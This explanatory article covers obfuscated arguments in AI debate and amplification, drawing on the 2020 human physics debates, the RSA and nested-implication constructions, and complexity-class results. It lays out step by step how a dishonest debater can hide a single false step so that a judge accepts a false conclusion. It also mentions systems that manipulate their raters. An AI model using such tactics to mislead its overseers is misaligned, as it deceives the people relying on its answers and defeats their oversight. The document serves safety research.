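# Obfuscated arguments as a limit on the performance of AI debate and amplification

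## Debate, amplification and what a performance ceiling means

Debate and amplification are two methods for training AI systems to answer questions that people cannot check unaided. Researchers at OpenAI published both in 2018. In debate, two AI systems argue over an answer, and a weaker judge, a person or a smaller model, rewards the winner. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by handing parts of it to copies of a model, and the model learns to imitate the result. Both methods depend on breaking a question into pieces small enough to judge. Obfuscated arguments are a suspected weakness of both methods and may keep the systems they produce from performing as well as the same models otherwise could.

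### Answers that nobody can check

A model learns from a training signal, a score that rises when its output is good. This signal is easy to supply when a program can compute the score, as with a game of Go or a test suite for code. Otherwise, people either demonstrate the task or rate the model's attempts. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, which a single person can neither do nor understand well enough to rate someone else's work. Developers could in principle wait for the results, but measuring the effect of a policy on economic growth takes years, which makes training very slow. They therefore use a measurable proxy, such as reported user satisfaction, and a system that strongly optimizes the proxy may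 learn to make its results look better than they are or to manipulate the people giving the ratings.

The difficulty grows as AI systems take on longer pieces of work. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) imagine an AI agent carrying out a research project in quantitative social science. The agent must make dozens of decisions that each have several defensible options, and follow unwritten rules, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then writing up whichever looks most surprising. Even an expert would find it very hard to judge the finished work directly. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a physicist who is paid according to how good the answers look to a layperson, and so has an incentive to give lazy and incorrect ones.

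One remedy is to have a second AI system look for mistakes. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, give the example of a model that drafts legal contracts several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to check a whole contract, but if another model points to a flaw in a few lines, a person can read those lines and decide whether the flaw is real. But the criticism may itself be wrong in a way the person cannot see, so someone has to criticise the criticism. Debate repeats this process until the disagreement is small enough to settle.

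### How a debate runs

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) set out the original rules for debate. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and at the end a judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one agent gains the other loses. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game, and Irving and colleagues treat whether this holds in any given setting as an empirical question.

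Recursive debate adds rules about what the debaters may argue about next. In the version Barnes and colleagues had developed by the end of 2019, each debater supports a position with two to four short claims and then raises objections to the opponent's claims. The opponent either concedes or challenges each objection. The next round covers only one challenged objection, and the debaters drop the others. The debate ends at a fixed depth or when nobody challenges anything further. The judge then decides the last round, and that verdict settles the entire debate.

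*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the narrowing with a pull request, a proposed set of changes to code. Alice is the debater who wrote the code, and Bob is the reviewer.

1. Bob claims that a particular function returns the wrong value on a certain input.
2. Alice traces the function through that input, step by step, and argues that the value is right.
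3. Bob picks one step of the trace, a call to a library function, and says that the library does not behave as Alice claims.
4. Alice cites the library's documentation.
5. Bob answers that the production environment runs a different version from the one in the documentation.

The judge now has to check which version of a library is installed. That takes a moment and requires no understanding of the pull request.

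A version number can reasonably settle a debate about thousands of lines of code because Alice and Bob chose which points to dispute. Bob wants to win, so he should have steered towards the weakest point he could find. If that point holds up, the rest of the code probably does too. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where an amateur can learn something about which of two professionals is stronger by seeing who wins, without following the moves. The inference works only if the players stick to one line of argument. In the researchers' holiday example, Alice proposes Alaska, Bob counters with Bali, and Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. If she had said "Hawaii" instead, she should have lost, because Bali was already a sufficient answer to Alaska.

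The inference also requires skilled players. Beth Barnes, who worked on the human experiments at OpenAI, told the interviewer Daniel Filan that a single transcript is evidence for the winning answer only if the losing side really raised the relevant criticisms. Debate supplies a training signal. Over many debates, rewards should push the model towards answers that withstand criticism, which developers hope are the correct ones. People need not judge every debate, because a model can learn to imitate their verdicts. After training, a user can ask the model a question and take its opening answer without running a debate.

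### The tree behind the argument

Alice and Bob followed one path through a much larger structure. Suppose Alice splits her claim into *q* subclaims, splits each of those into *q* more, and continues for *d* levels. This produces a decomposition tree of width *q* and depth *d*, with *q*<sup>*d*</sup> claims, called leaves, at the bottom. With ten subclaims at each split and six levels, there are a million leaves, and a debate reaches only one. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes having people judge every leaf as the "prohibitively expensive" computation that debate is meant to speed up. Often the AI system could not write out the tree, because, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, a computation that is short in a form the AI can judge may become unmanageably long in a form a human can judge.

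In the simplest kind of tree, a claim is true if all its subclaims are true. A false claim at the top therefore has at least one false subclaim, which has a false subclaim of its own, and so on down to a leaf where the judge can see the error. Bob wins by following the false claims down to that leaf. If Alice's claim is true and she has split it correctly, every branch Bob can choose leads to a true leaf.

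In an analysis of debate, the honest debater defends the correct answer with true statements, and the dishonest debater defends a wrong answer by whatever means will win. Experimenters who use human debaters assign these roles in advance. In training, nobody assigns them, and both agents can give the same answer. Designers still study the dishonest debater because if lying wins debates, training will tend to produce agents that lie.

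Theorists want a debate protocol to guarantee completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest debater with a correct answer wins, whatever the opponent does. Soundness means that a debater with a wrong answer gains nothing, however clever the argument, as long as the opponent plays properly.

### Amplification

Amplification uses the same sort of tree as debate, but it has no opponent, and it trains a model to reproduce the tree a layer at a time instead of testing one path. In the version by Christiano and colleagues, a person receives a question, writes subquestions, passes them to copies of the current model and combines the replies into an answer. The model then trains to predict that answer. At first the model replies at random, so the person does all the work and the model learns only the simplest answers. With those answers available, the person can manage slightly harder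 questions, the model learns to answer these too, and the cycle repeats. If all goes well, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of that person and answers without needing subquestions. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes the theoretical limit of training by imitation as HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), a vast tree of people who consult one another.

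### The ceiling

After a series of debates between people in 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* set out a demanding goal for such methods. If a model can efficiently find the correct answer to a problem, training should favour that answer, with a manageable number of human judgements and a reasonable amount of computation. A method stops meeting this goal at its performance ceiling, which is the hardest level of question on which it can still reward the correct answer, compared with what the model itself can solve. The natural alternative is an unconstrained system, a model of the same size and compute that developers train without making it justify its answers through debate or amplification.

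Barnes and Christiano observe that a human expert is often right to be 90% confident in an answer without being able to write down, in reasonable time, an argument for it that a layperson could verify at every step. The expert's confidence rests on years of experience, which can't always be broken into steps. If a model has an answer in the same way, debate may have no reliable way to reward it for giving that answer.

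Any such limit comes from the reward, since debate doesn't restrict the design of the network. Irving and colleagues hoped that fully trained debaters would be about as strong as agents trained with no safety measures, which they called "unrestricted AI". They recognized that this might fail because playing the debate game could take more model capacity than knowing the answer. They replied that direct training often needs auxiliary networks anyway, so debate's extra machinery may not be a special burden. They added that looking for counterarguments is a good way to think, and a strong model might do it unprompted. Finally, they suggested that people may not want answers that nobody can explain. That is reasonable, but with this reply they concede the loss of performance and defend it as worthwhile.

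That last reply has some merit, though, because the unconstrained system is an awkward benchmark. If its developers trained it on human approval, it learned to give answers that look right, and greater ability does not guarantee that those answers are true. A debate-trained system could have less knowledge and still give more reliable answers.

### What a system can do and what it costs to train

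Hubinger separates two often blurred meanings of "competitive". A method is performance competitive if, when it succeeds, the resulting system can do the jobs for which people want advanced AI. It is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use it without losing that lead. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) keeps the distinction but uses the term "implementation competitiveness" instead of "training competitiveness".

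Amplification's performance depends on whether people can always divide a task they cannot do into easier ones. If some problems require flashes of intuition that no tree of people can reproduce, amplification will fall short on those problems however many resources it is given. How much computation training takes is a separate question, and the early evidence on it was encouraging. On five small algorithmic tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that amplification needed about twice as much computation per question as ordinary training on the correct answers, and modestly more training steps. But a hand-written program divided up the tasks in those experiments, so the result is weak evidence of how much computation amplification would need when people have to divide up messy real questions.

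Hubinger had mixed views on how practical debate would be to train. Self-play, in which a system trains against copies of itself, had already produced very strong players of Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft. But debate, unlike those games, needs a human judge, which limits how much data a developer can collect. Training a model to predict the human verdicts would ease the shortage but raise its own safety concerns. He was more hopeful about performance, citing complexity theory results on what arbitrarily strong debaters could prove to a limited judge. He added that no real model is arbitrarily strong, a caveat that matters more than the results themselves when considering obfuscated arguments.

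In practice the two questions are hard to separate. A developer with unlimited money could pay people to judge all million leaves of the tree above, and they would find every flaw visible at a leaf. A performance ceiling therefore means little without a statement of how much human judgement and computation it assumes.

### Two ways to fall short

A protocol that rejects correct answers fails at completeness, which limits the model's capability. Training steers the model away from true answers it cannot defend and towards easier answers or "I don't know". If the protocol accepts wrong answers, it fails at soundness. This is a safety problem because training then reinforces whatever produced the winning falsehood, and the people who rely on the system have no warning. Accuracy alone can hide the difference between these failures. A system that answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly and declines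 the rest has the same accuracy as one that answers 80 correctly and gives confident falsehoods for the other 20.

Irving and colleagues wrote that "honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous." They recognised that this preference has a limit, since debate is useless if the best strategy is always to claim that nothing can be known. But a developer would notice a system that always pleaded ignorance. It is much harder to notice when a debater should have admitted ignorance but its opponent could not show it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accordingly designed their protocol to keep out false arguments, even though this means rejecting some correct ones.

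An obfuscated argument is a long argument with a few false steps. Both debaters know that its conclusion is false, but neither can find a false step. The worry is that a judge cannot tell such an argument from a long, correct one, and so must either accept some false conclusions or reject some true ones.

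## The 2020 physics debates in which the problem was found

Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI found obfuscated arguments while testing debate with human participants. Human experts stood in for highly capable models. Two people who understood a physics problem argued about the answer in front of a judge who did not understand it. One debater had the honest role and the other had the dishonest role.

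Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, L.C. Epstein's book of short puzzles that require careful conceptual thought but little calculation. In one of them, as neorich retells it on a physics forum, an iceberg floats in each of three baths full to the brim. The first iceberg contains an air bubble, the second a pocket of unfrozen water and the third a railway spike. When the ice melts, the water level stays the same in the first two baths and drops in the third. Barnes and colleagues wanted questions like this, which debaters could answer confidently but attentive judges often got wrong, and which no single decisive argument would settle. They had trouble with a question about slinkies because videos clearly showed what a slinky does, but none of the debaters could find a good explanation of why.

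The team set a standard that judges should pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. The researchers originally planned to show transcripts to many workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and compare their accuracy with that of workers who had seen nothing, or only one side's explanation. They dropped this plan partly because workers rushed. Rushing was not the main problem, though, because the debates also failed with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. From then on the team mostly ran debates internally, looked for ways to make the rules fail, fixed the rules and tried again. This found failures quickly but did not measure how often they happened.

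By August 2020 the rules seemed good enough to test with outsiders. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, Barnes invited people who were "very good at argumentation and deception" to play the dishonest side against trained honest debaters. The questions now included a few probability puzzles, and the judges had five minutes for the final round. Barnes expected that a practiced honest debater who understood the answer would win.

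Workers recruited as judges through the site Positly gave poor verdicts, apparently because they were inattentive or reasoned badly. Barnes and Christiano therefore accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. The physics requirement kept out anyone who might already know the answers. To keep debaters from wasting rounds on definitions, another person ruled on what the wording of a question meant. This person knew no more physics than the judges and saw neither the debate nor the answer.

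### The failures that the team could repair

In the first debates, people wrote to each other in messages of up to 350 characters, and the dishonest debater could dodge questions. In a debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the iceberg's density varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand what "varying" meant and then asked a different question. The recursive format, in which each round takes up one disputed claim from the round before, made dodging harder.

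It also let a debater give a false impression by making several true claims, because the opponent had to attack a single claim and none was false. The team added an option for debaters to argue, in any round, about which answer was better given everything both sides had said. They also stopped asking judges whether claims were true and had them choose the better of two answers instead, because truth is not always well defined. For example, it is unclear whether "the King of France is bald" is false, given that France has no king.

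Ambiguity was harder to deal with. In one debate about an iceberg floating in a bath, the dishonest debater argued that when the air trapped in the ice escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and the water spills over. "The iceberg" can mean the ice alone or the ice with its trapped air. The ice alone does displace more water once the air has gone, but the bath would overflow only if the total displacement increased, which it does not. The dishonest debater could use whichever meaning suited the step being challenged, and a judge looking at that step alone would not notice the switch.

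The fix was cross-examination, which later theoretical work formalized. The opponent may question a copy of the debater saved when it made the original statement. This copy has no information about which step the opponent will attack, so it must either settle on one meaning or contradict itself when asked several times. Because people can't be copied, the human versions instead had debaters replay the debate from the disputed statement, or brought in a teammate who had seen only the debate up to that point.

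Debates could also go on forever. When a randomly selected debater chose the next topic, the dishonest debater could keep asking the same question, so the debate never reached anything the judge could settle. The team responded with recursion payments, which deduct a small part of a debater's score each time they choose where the debate goes next. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is loses a few points on the way to it, then wins and recovers them, while a dishonest debater who attacks a sound argument keeps losing points without finding a flaw.

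Probabilities needed a different fix, because a judge who picks the number closer to the outcome rewards exaggeration. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. The judge will prefer the dishonest debater 98 times out of 100. Barnes and Christiano therefore scored debaters by the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they had given to the actual outcome. Under this rule the dishonest debater gains ln(0.9999/0.98), about 0.02, when the claim is true and loses ln(0.02/0.0001), about 5.3, when it is false, so exaggerating loses about 0.09 on average.

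The last rule change dealt with answers that depend on each other. An honest debater may know that claims A and B cannot both be true but not know which is false. Giving each a 50% chance leaves out that knowledge, because it suggests that both could be true. Under the revised rules, the debater can say that A is 50% likely and that B is certainly false if A is true.

Most of these repairs help a debater who knows what is wrong with the other side's case show it to the judge. Barnes told Filan that "the magic" in recursion payments is that they use the debaters' knowledge of where the mistake is, which a judge could only guess. The scoring rules let an uncertain debater state the uncertainty honestly, but they do not help the debater find the mistake.

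### Arguments that neither side could fault

The team had encountered the remaining problem by the end of 2019, in a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes was playing both sides. The dishonest argument used Bernoulli's principle, according to which pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. Applied to the pipes, the principle seemed to imply that the pressure was higher in one of them, which would make its water squirt further. Barnes believed that without friction the two pipes had to squirt equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine from them. The honest side was therefore fairly sure that the conclusion was wrong, but could not identify the faulty step.

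The honest debater could still have presented the perpetual motion argument, which is short and persuasive. But the judge would then have had to compare two whole arguments, and Barnes and colleagues doubted that this would work in fields the judge does not understand. They wanted the verdict to rest on one very small claim. Under their rules at the time, an argument counted as correct if the opponent could not point out a flaw in it.

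By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano believed that they could construct such an argument for every physics question they had been studying. Their general recipe goes roughly as follows:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend, which may be false.
2. Pick a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
3. Make sure that the subclaim sounds like something an honest debater would say, and that it is substantial enough to support your answer if people assume it when it is false.
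4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer.
5. Defend each of those two claims in the same way.

The strategy works mainly because of the 50% in the second step. If the answer is wrong, then either the subclaim is false or it does not imply the answer. The opponent would attack the subclaim if it were obviously false, or the implication if the subclaim were obviously true, but at even odds has no reason to prefer either. After six such splits, an opponent who guesses each time has a one in 64 chance of ending up at a single hidden flaw. The dishonest debater either ends up defending something true or accumulates many false assumptions, from which it is easy to reach a false conclusion. Barnes and Christiano also give a version in formal logic, in which the flaw is equally likely to be at any of the leaves.

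One of their dishonest argument trees defends the answer "It speeds up". This fits their train track problem. 15ongm posted a version of it on another forum page, in which a streetcar coasts without friction around a large circular track and then switches to a smaller one. The streetcar's speed does not change, because the rails push it only sideways. But "it speeds up" is tempting to anyone who remembers that spinning skaters turn faster when they pull in their arms.

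The tree begins with that answer and two subquestions. The dishonest debater answers "yes" to both, and the two answers together are supposed to imply that the car speeds up. Each "yes" is supported by answers to its own subquestions, and so on down the tree. The honest debater gives an alternative to each dishonest answer. The argument fails if the answers below some node do not imply the answer at that node, or if a dishonest answer is obviously worse than the honest alternative. An honest debater who knows that the car keeps its speed knows that the tree must contain a mistake. But at the early branches it is unclear which half contains it, and Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find it except by examining every node.

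### The honest trees beside them

A judge could reject such trees by their appearance if correct arguments looked different. To check whether they do, Barnes and Christiano drew partial trees for correct answers to two of the questions, which they called "Switch" and "Three bergs". The Switch tree had around 30 nodes with less than half of it expanded. It was also fairly conjunctive, meaning that an error at any one of many nodes could make the whole argument fail.

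The two sides barely disagreed at the leaves. Where they differed most, the honest debater gave a probability of about 100% and the dishonest one gave 96%. Raising many small doubts is a good tactic for attacking a correct argument, because no single doubt looks unreasonable and the doubts add up. If an argument had 30 independent steps, each with a 96% chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would be about 29%.

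The judge would have to be very sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. If "about 100%" means 99.9%, the logarithmic score favors that figure over 96% only when the judge is about 99% confident that the claim is true, and a layperson with five minutes can seldom be that sure of anything in physics. Barnes and Christiano report the same threshold for many of the leaves and call it "probably unreasonable".

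The iceberg tree had more than 20 nodes and had reached a leaf in only one branch. At one node the honest debater would probably have lost, because the author had not thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations would support it. The fix was to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the berg: gravity, buoyancy in water and buoyancy in air. The forum question shows how easy it is to overlook buoyancy in air. According to neorich, the trapped air has weight and so makes the berg displace a little extra water, but when the ice melts the air floats away, so the level should drop. This argument leaves out the slight lift that the surrounding air gives the berg, though it sounds more careful than the book's answer. To answer it, an honest debater has to bring in another force, which makes the correct argument longer.

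In both cases, the judge has a long argument and two debaters who disagree about how likely it is to contain a mistake. One says that the risk is low enough to trust the conclusion, and the other says that there is a mistake but cannot say where. Every step of an honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step of an obfuscated one, so the judge learns very little from checking steps unless the debate happens to reach one of the rare false ones.

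Even the honest debater's probabilities don't show whether an argument is flawed. A reader of the post noticed that in the tree for another problem, about a ball on a string, the honest debater had doubted each part of the dishonest argument equally, as someone who knew only that the conclusion was false would do. A dishonest debater facing a correct argument can give the same numbers.

The similarity also depends on what the honest debater can prove about the search for mistakes. If the judge knew that the opponent would have found any existing flaw, the opponent's failure to show one would be good evidence for the argument. Barnes and Christiano's problem arises when the honest debater cannot prove that the opponent would have found any flaw. The claim may be untrue, the debater may not know whether it is true, or the debater may know it only through an intuition built up over many examples.

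### How much the debates establish

Barnes acknowledged that this evidence was informal, telling Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that people can reliably construct such arguments. The team had written some, reviewed them and concluded that a practiced debater could probably produce them in general. They did not publish how often obfuscated arguments beat honest ones, or how often judges mistook one for the other. They also did not systematically ask other physics experts to find the flaws in the dishonest trees. That test would have been useful because a flaw that one debater misses under time pressure is a much smaller problem than one that every expert misses.

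The post's acknowledgements list four people who took part in many debates, along with a few contractors, and one person played both sides of the Bernoulli debate. With so few debaters, it is hard to tell whether the problem lay in debate itself or in how these particular people debated. The weak node in the iceberg tree also suggests that the honest arguments could have been better. An honest debater who relied on several independent lines of evidence, instead of one long chain, might have produced a tree that held up despite a few errors.

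Nearly all the debates were about physics puzzles. These suit long chains of reasoning in which every step matters, so they may make obfuscation look more common than it would be in questions where many separate facts support the answer. The researchers also trained no models. Barnes suspected that models might be better at obfuscation than people, who are not naturally good at it. But trained models might also be better at finding the flaws, so we can't tell from the human debates which side would gain.

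Barnes and Christiano also found obfuscated arguments in debates where people wrote freely, so the structured rules do not seem to be the only cause. The importance of these arguments is harder to judge in free-form debates, because a dishonest debater has many other ways to cause confusion. The debates are good evidence that the problem can arise in ordinary language, even among people trying to design rules that prevent it, but weak evidence about how often it would arise in training.

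### Could the honest side expose the tactic?

The reader who commented on the ball problem also proposed a remedy. If an expert can usually build a false argument whose flaw an equal expert cannot find, the honest debater should start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is one of these. An argument might look suspicious as a whole even if each step looks fine.

Barnes and Christiano had already considered two possible signs of dishonesty. Dishonest arguments do not follow the reasoning that led the debater to a belief, and they tend to be long and complicated. Both signs would also count against many correct arguments, because an honest expert often reaches an answer through shortcuts and instinct, and then has to build a different and much longer argument for a layperson.

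Barnes agreed that a debate about the argument itself was "the obvious next step", but doubted that the honest side could win it. An expert who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach will turn out messy and another clean. In the interview with Filan, Barnes gave the example of a debater who says that analyzing a problem through energy usually works better than analyzing it through forces, and an opponent who replies that forces have worked better in their experience. To settle this, the debaters would have to go back over every problem they had ever worked on, and neither remembers them well enough. The expert's own suspicion is also not enough, because the judge has to see what is suspicious.

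This reply is strongest when the expert's suspicion comes from long practice, and weaker when the field has explicit knowledge about which tasks are hard. Barnes and Christiano introduce the problem with a number-theory example in which the honest debater might be able to explain why a mistake should be easy to find in one argument but not in the other, so they did not expect that example to defeat debate in practice. The physics arguments worried them more because they could see no comparable explanation to give the judge.

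## How one false step can be hidden, and how far the ceiling falls

The physics trees of 2020 suggested that a debater can hide a mistake from an equally skilled opponent, but this is hard to prove with physics questions. In arithmetic and logic, one can count the false steps exactly and calculate how often a random check would find one. The same calculations explain why the theoretical reach of debate, which looked enormous in 2018, had shrunk so much by the end of 2020.

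### Hiding a factor

Suppose that *x* is the product of two very large secret primes. The RSA cryptosystem depends on such numbers, and Barnes and Christiano use the 617-digit RSA-2048 as their example. The question is whether *x* has any prime factors smaller than itself. It does, and a computer can quickly show this without finding them.

Fast tests check for a property that every prime has. By Fermat's little theorem, if *p* is an odd prime, then 2<sup>*p*−1</sup> leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *p*. For 91, the remainder of 2<sup>90</sup> is 64, so 91 is not prime. The calculation shows this without finding the factors of 91, which are 7 and 13. The Miller-Rabin test, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues use in their version of the example, is a more reliable test based on the same idea.

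In that version, Alice defends the false answer that *x* is prime:

1. She divides the numbers between 1 and *x* into *q* intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of *x*.
2. Bob picks one interval to dispute.
3. Alice divides that interval into *q* smaller ones and makes the same claim about each.
4. They continue until the interval holds a single number, and the judge checks whether it divides *x*.

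With ten intervals per round, a debate about RSA-2048 would take 617 rounds, and the judge would do one division at the end. The range contains more than 10<sup>616</sup> numbers, and exactly two of them divide *x*. Bob has run the primality test, so he knows that Alice is wrong, but he would have to know a factor to pick the false interval every time. Each correct choice would in effect give him one more digit of the factor, so if he could choose correctly and reliably, he could break RSA.

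Bob can also argue for the correct answer. In Barnes and Christiano's account, he reports that the test declares *x* composite, states a lemma, and says that the lemma guarantees the test. Alice replies that one of these steps must be wrong, though she can't say which, the same objection Bob has just made to her intervals.

Barnes and Christiano did not expect this number-theory example to defeat debate in practice. Bob can explain that finding an error in a proof about a primality test is far easier than factoring a huge number, so Alice's failure to find an error is much stronger evidence than his. Judges could learn to reject any argument that amounts to a search for factors. In other fields the difference in difficulty is less obvious, and Barnes and Christiano note that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

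A reader of their post asked why the judge couldn't check all of Bob's proof. The question is reasonable, because proofs that such tests work are short enough to write out. The example therefore shows a weakness in following a single path through a tree, but it does not yet show that any knowledge is out of reach.

A debater can also hide a mistake without cryptography. Barnes and colleagues had described a counting problem a year earlier. Two debaters can count objects exactly in small intervals but have only a rough method for large ones, except for one very large interval whose exact total they know. The dishonest debater adds a small excess to that total and divides it evenly between the two halves, then between the quarters, and so on. At each split the excess is too small for the rough method to detect. If the original excess is 16 and there are 20 splits, about 16 of the roughly one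 million small intervals end up with a wrong count. An opponent who chooses at random has roughly a 1 in 65,000 chance of finding one.

### A tree with exactly one false leaf

Barnes and Christiano's logical construction needs only one rule: "P implies Q" is false when P is true and Q is false, and it is true in every other case. Alice must defend a false claim F. She picks a proposition A that is as likely to be true as false, as far as either debater can tell, and makes two claims:

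- (1) A.
- (2) A implies F.

Together these claims prove F, so at least one of them is false. If A is true, claim 2 is false, and if A is false, claim 1 is false. Bob cannot tell which claim to attack.

Alice then defends each claim using a new proposition, B for the first and C for the second:

- (1.1) B implies A.
- (1.2) (B implies A) implies A.
- (2.1) C implies (A implies F).
- (2.2) (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F).

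Claims 1.1 and 1.2 together prove A, and claims 2.1 and 2.2 together prove "A implies F". Bob therefore can't object that the conclusion doesn't follow. Exactly one of the four leaves is false in every case:

| A | B or C | The only false leaf |
|---|---|---|
| false | B true | 1.1 |
| false | B false | 1.2 |
| true | C true | 2.1 |
| true | C false | 2.2 |

In the first two rows A is false, which makes "A implies F" true. Claims 2.1 and 2.2 both end in that statement, so they are true as well. If B is true, 1.1 is false because it leads from a true statement to a false one, while 1.2 is true because it starts from a false statement. If B is false, 1.1 is true and 1.2 is false. The last two rows work the same way, with C in place of B. Since A, B and C are independent and equally likely to be true or false, each leaf is false with probability 1/4.

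The nested form limits the number of mistakes Bob can find. A true claim has only true claims below it, and a false claim has exactly one false claim directly below it. If Alice had instead defended A with "B" and "B implies A", she could have supported a true A with a false B, which would have added extra mistakes to the tree.

Alice can therefore repeat the step as often as she likes. After ten levels the tree has 1,024 leaves. Exactly one is false, and each has a 1/1,024 chance of being the false one. The full tree uses 1,023 propositions, but Alice needs only the ten on the path the debate follows. When the debate ends, both debaters agree that the disputed leaf is about 99.9% likely to be true. A judge who relies on that probability will side with Alice, even though F is false.

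Bob has trouble finding the false leaf only because he can't tell which propositions are true. If he could find out whether A is true, and then whether each later proposition on his path is true, he would reach the false leaf after ten answers. Alice therefore has to choose propositions that neither of them can settle.

### How rarely a random check finds the flaw

Suppose the judge can check any leaf perfectly, and a tree of width *q* and depth *d* has one false leaf. A debater who chooses at random stays on the false branch with probability 1/*q* at each level, so the chance of reaching the false leaf is 1/*q*<sup>*d*</sup>, or one in a million in the earlier tree with a million leaves.

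Repeating the debate doesn't help much. It takes *q*<sup>*d*</sup> random debates on average to find the flaw, and about three times as many to have a 95% chance of finding it. Reading every leaf once would be less work for the judge.

Judging errors make the effect on training even worse. Suppose a judge misjudges one leaf in a hundred. A debater with a completely true argument loses 1% of debates, and one using the ten-level tree loses about 1.1%. Telling these rates apart reliably would take tens of thousands of debates on the same question, and every added level halves the difference.

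These odds apply to arguments that a single mistake can overturn. Li and colleagues note that a decisive mistake is much easier to hide when every subclaim has to be true than when a majority is enough. If a false conclusion needs *k* false leaves, checking a random leaf finds one of them with probability *k*/*q*<sup>*d*</sup>, which may be high. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checking would have found a flaw, either because the argument is small or because it takes many flaws to make it wrong.

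### What unlimited debaters could do

The original case for debate assumed that Bob never has to guess. To analyze the method, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Theorists use polynomial time as a rough definition of feasible computation. Exponential time can double with every added character, so it soon becomes infeasible as questions get longer.

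They then asked which questions such a judge could decide with help. The answers are complexity classes, which group problems by the resources needed to solve or check them.

| Class | Questions it contains | How a polynomial-time judge can decide them |
|---|---|---|
| NP | those where a "yes" has a short proof that is easy to check | by reading one debater's proof |
| MA | the same, but the checker may toss coins and has a small chance of error | by checking an argument that a debater has written out in full |
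| PSPACE | those a computer can solve with a feasible amount of memory, however long it takes | by debate, if the debaters have unlimited computing power |
| NEXP | those where a "yes" may need an exponentially long proof | by debate with cross-examination, if the debaters have unlimited computing power |

Each class contains the ones above it. MA stands for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin, who has unlimited computing power, gives a proof to Arthur, who has ordinary computing power and can flip coins.

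If only Alice speaks, the judge can decide whether there is a statement that proves her answer. If Bob can reply, the question becomes whether there is a statement that convinces the judge whatever Bob says. Each further turn adds another "there is a statement" or "whatever Bob says". Every problem in PSPACE can be written as such a chain with a feasible number of turns. Irving and colleagues concluded that every such problem has a polynomial-time judge under which perfect play leads to the right answer. PSPACE includes playing a version of Go perfectly with a limit on turns, and finding the result of a simulation that runs for exponentially many steps with a small state.

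An example of counting primes shows how debate exposes a lie. Suppose Alice says there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. She has to give a count for each half, so she claims five up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. Bob disputes the first half. Alice splits it into three primes up to 5 and two from 6 to 10, and Bob disputes the second part. After a few more splits, the judge only has to check whether one number is prime. Even with numbers hundreds of digits long, the debate takes at most a few thousand rounds, and the judge does nothing harder than addition, subtraction and one primality test.

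Bob, however, has to know the correct count for every interval in which he might need to spot a lie. For numbers of *n* binary digits, the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2<sup>*n*/2</sup> steps, which is infeasible for large *n*. They also imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in which one debater says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. The judge can follow that dispute to its end without knowing the field, but the debater must be able to find the mistake. Li and colleagues observe that finding a flawed subproblem may take much more computation than producing the subproblems.

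Cross-examination extends the result to NEXP. Without it, debate cannot go beyond PSPACE, because a computer with enough memory for one transcript could search all possible debates by backtracking. Barnes and colleagues consider a computation that runs for exponentially many steps and whose state at each step is too large for the judge to read. Alice can describe the state halfway through so vaguely that her description seems to fit both halves. Bob can't expose this by asking about one detail at a time, because Alice can choose each answer to suit the half under attack.

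Cross-examination removes this freedom because Bob can ask an earlier copy of Alice for any single digit of the state at any step. If her answers are consistent, they commit her to a full record of the computation, though nobody has to write it down. Bob can then show the judge one wrong step, which involves few enough digits for the judge to read. But he still needs to know where that step is in an exponentially long record.

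*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines "debate query complexity" as the smallest number of bits that a verifier must inspect to decide a debate correctly. This measures how much attention a debate requires from a human judge. Obfuscated arguments instead create work for the debater, who has to find something worth showing the judge.

### The fall to MA

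Irving and colleagues presented the PSPACE result as an analogy and did not expect trained models to solve every problem in the class. They took it to mean that the supervision signal need not limit performance, which would then depend only on the models and how well people could train them. Barnes and Christiano had similarly hoped that a model might represent a problem compactly, even if the human-readable version was exponentially large, and unpack only the parts that the judge needed.

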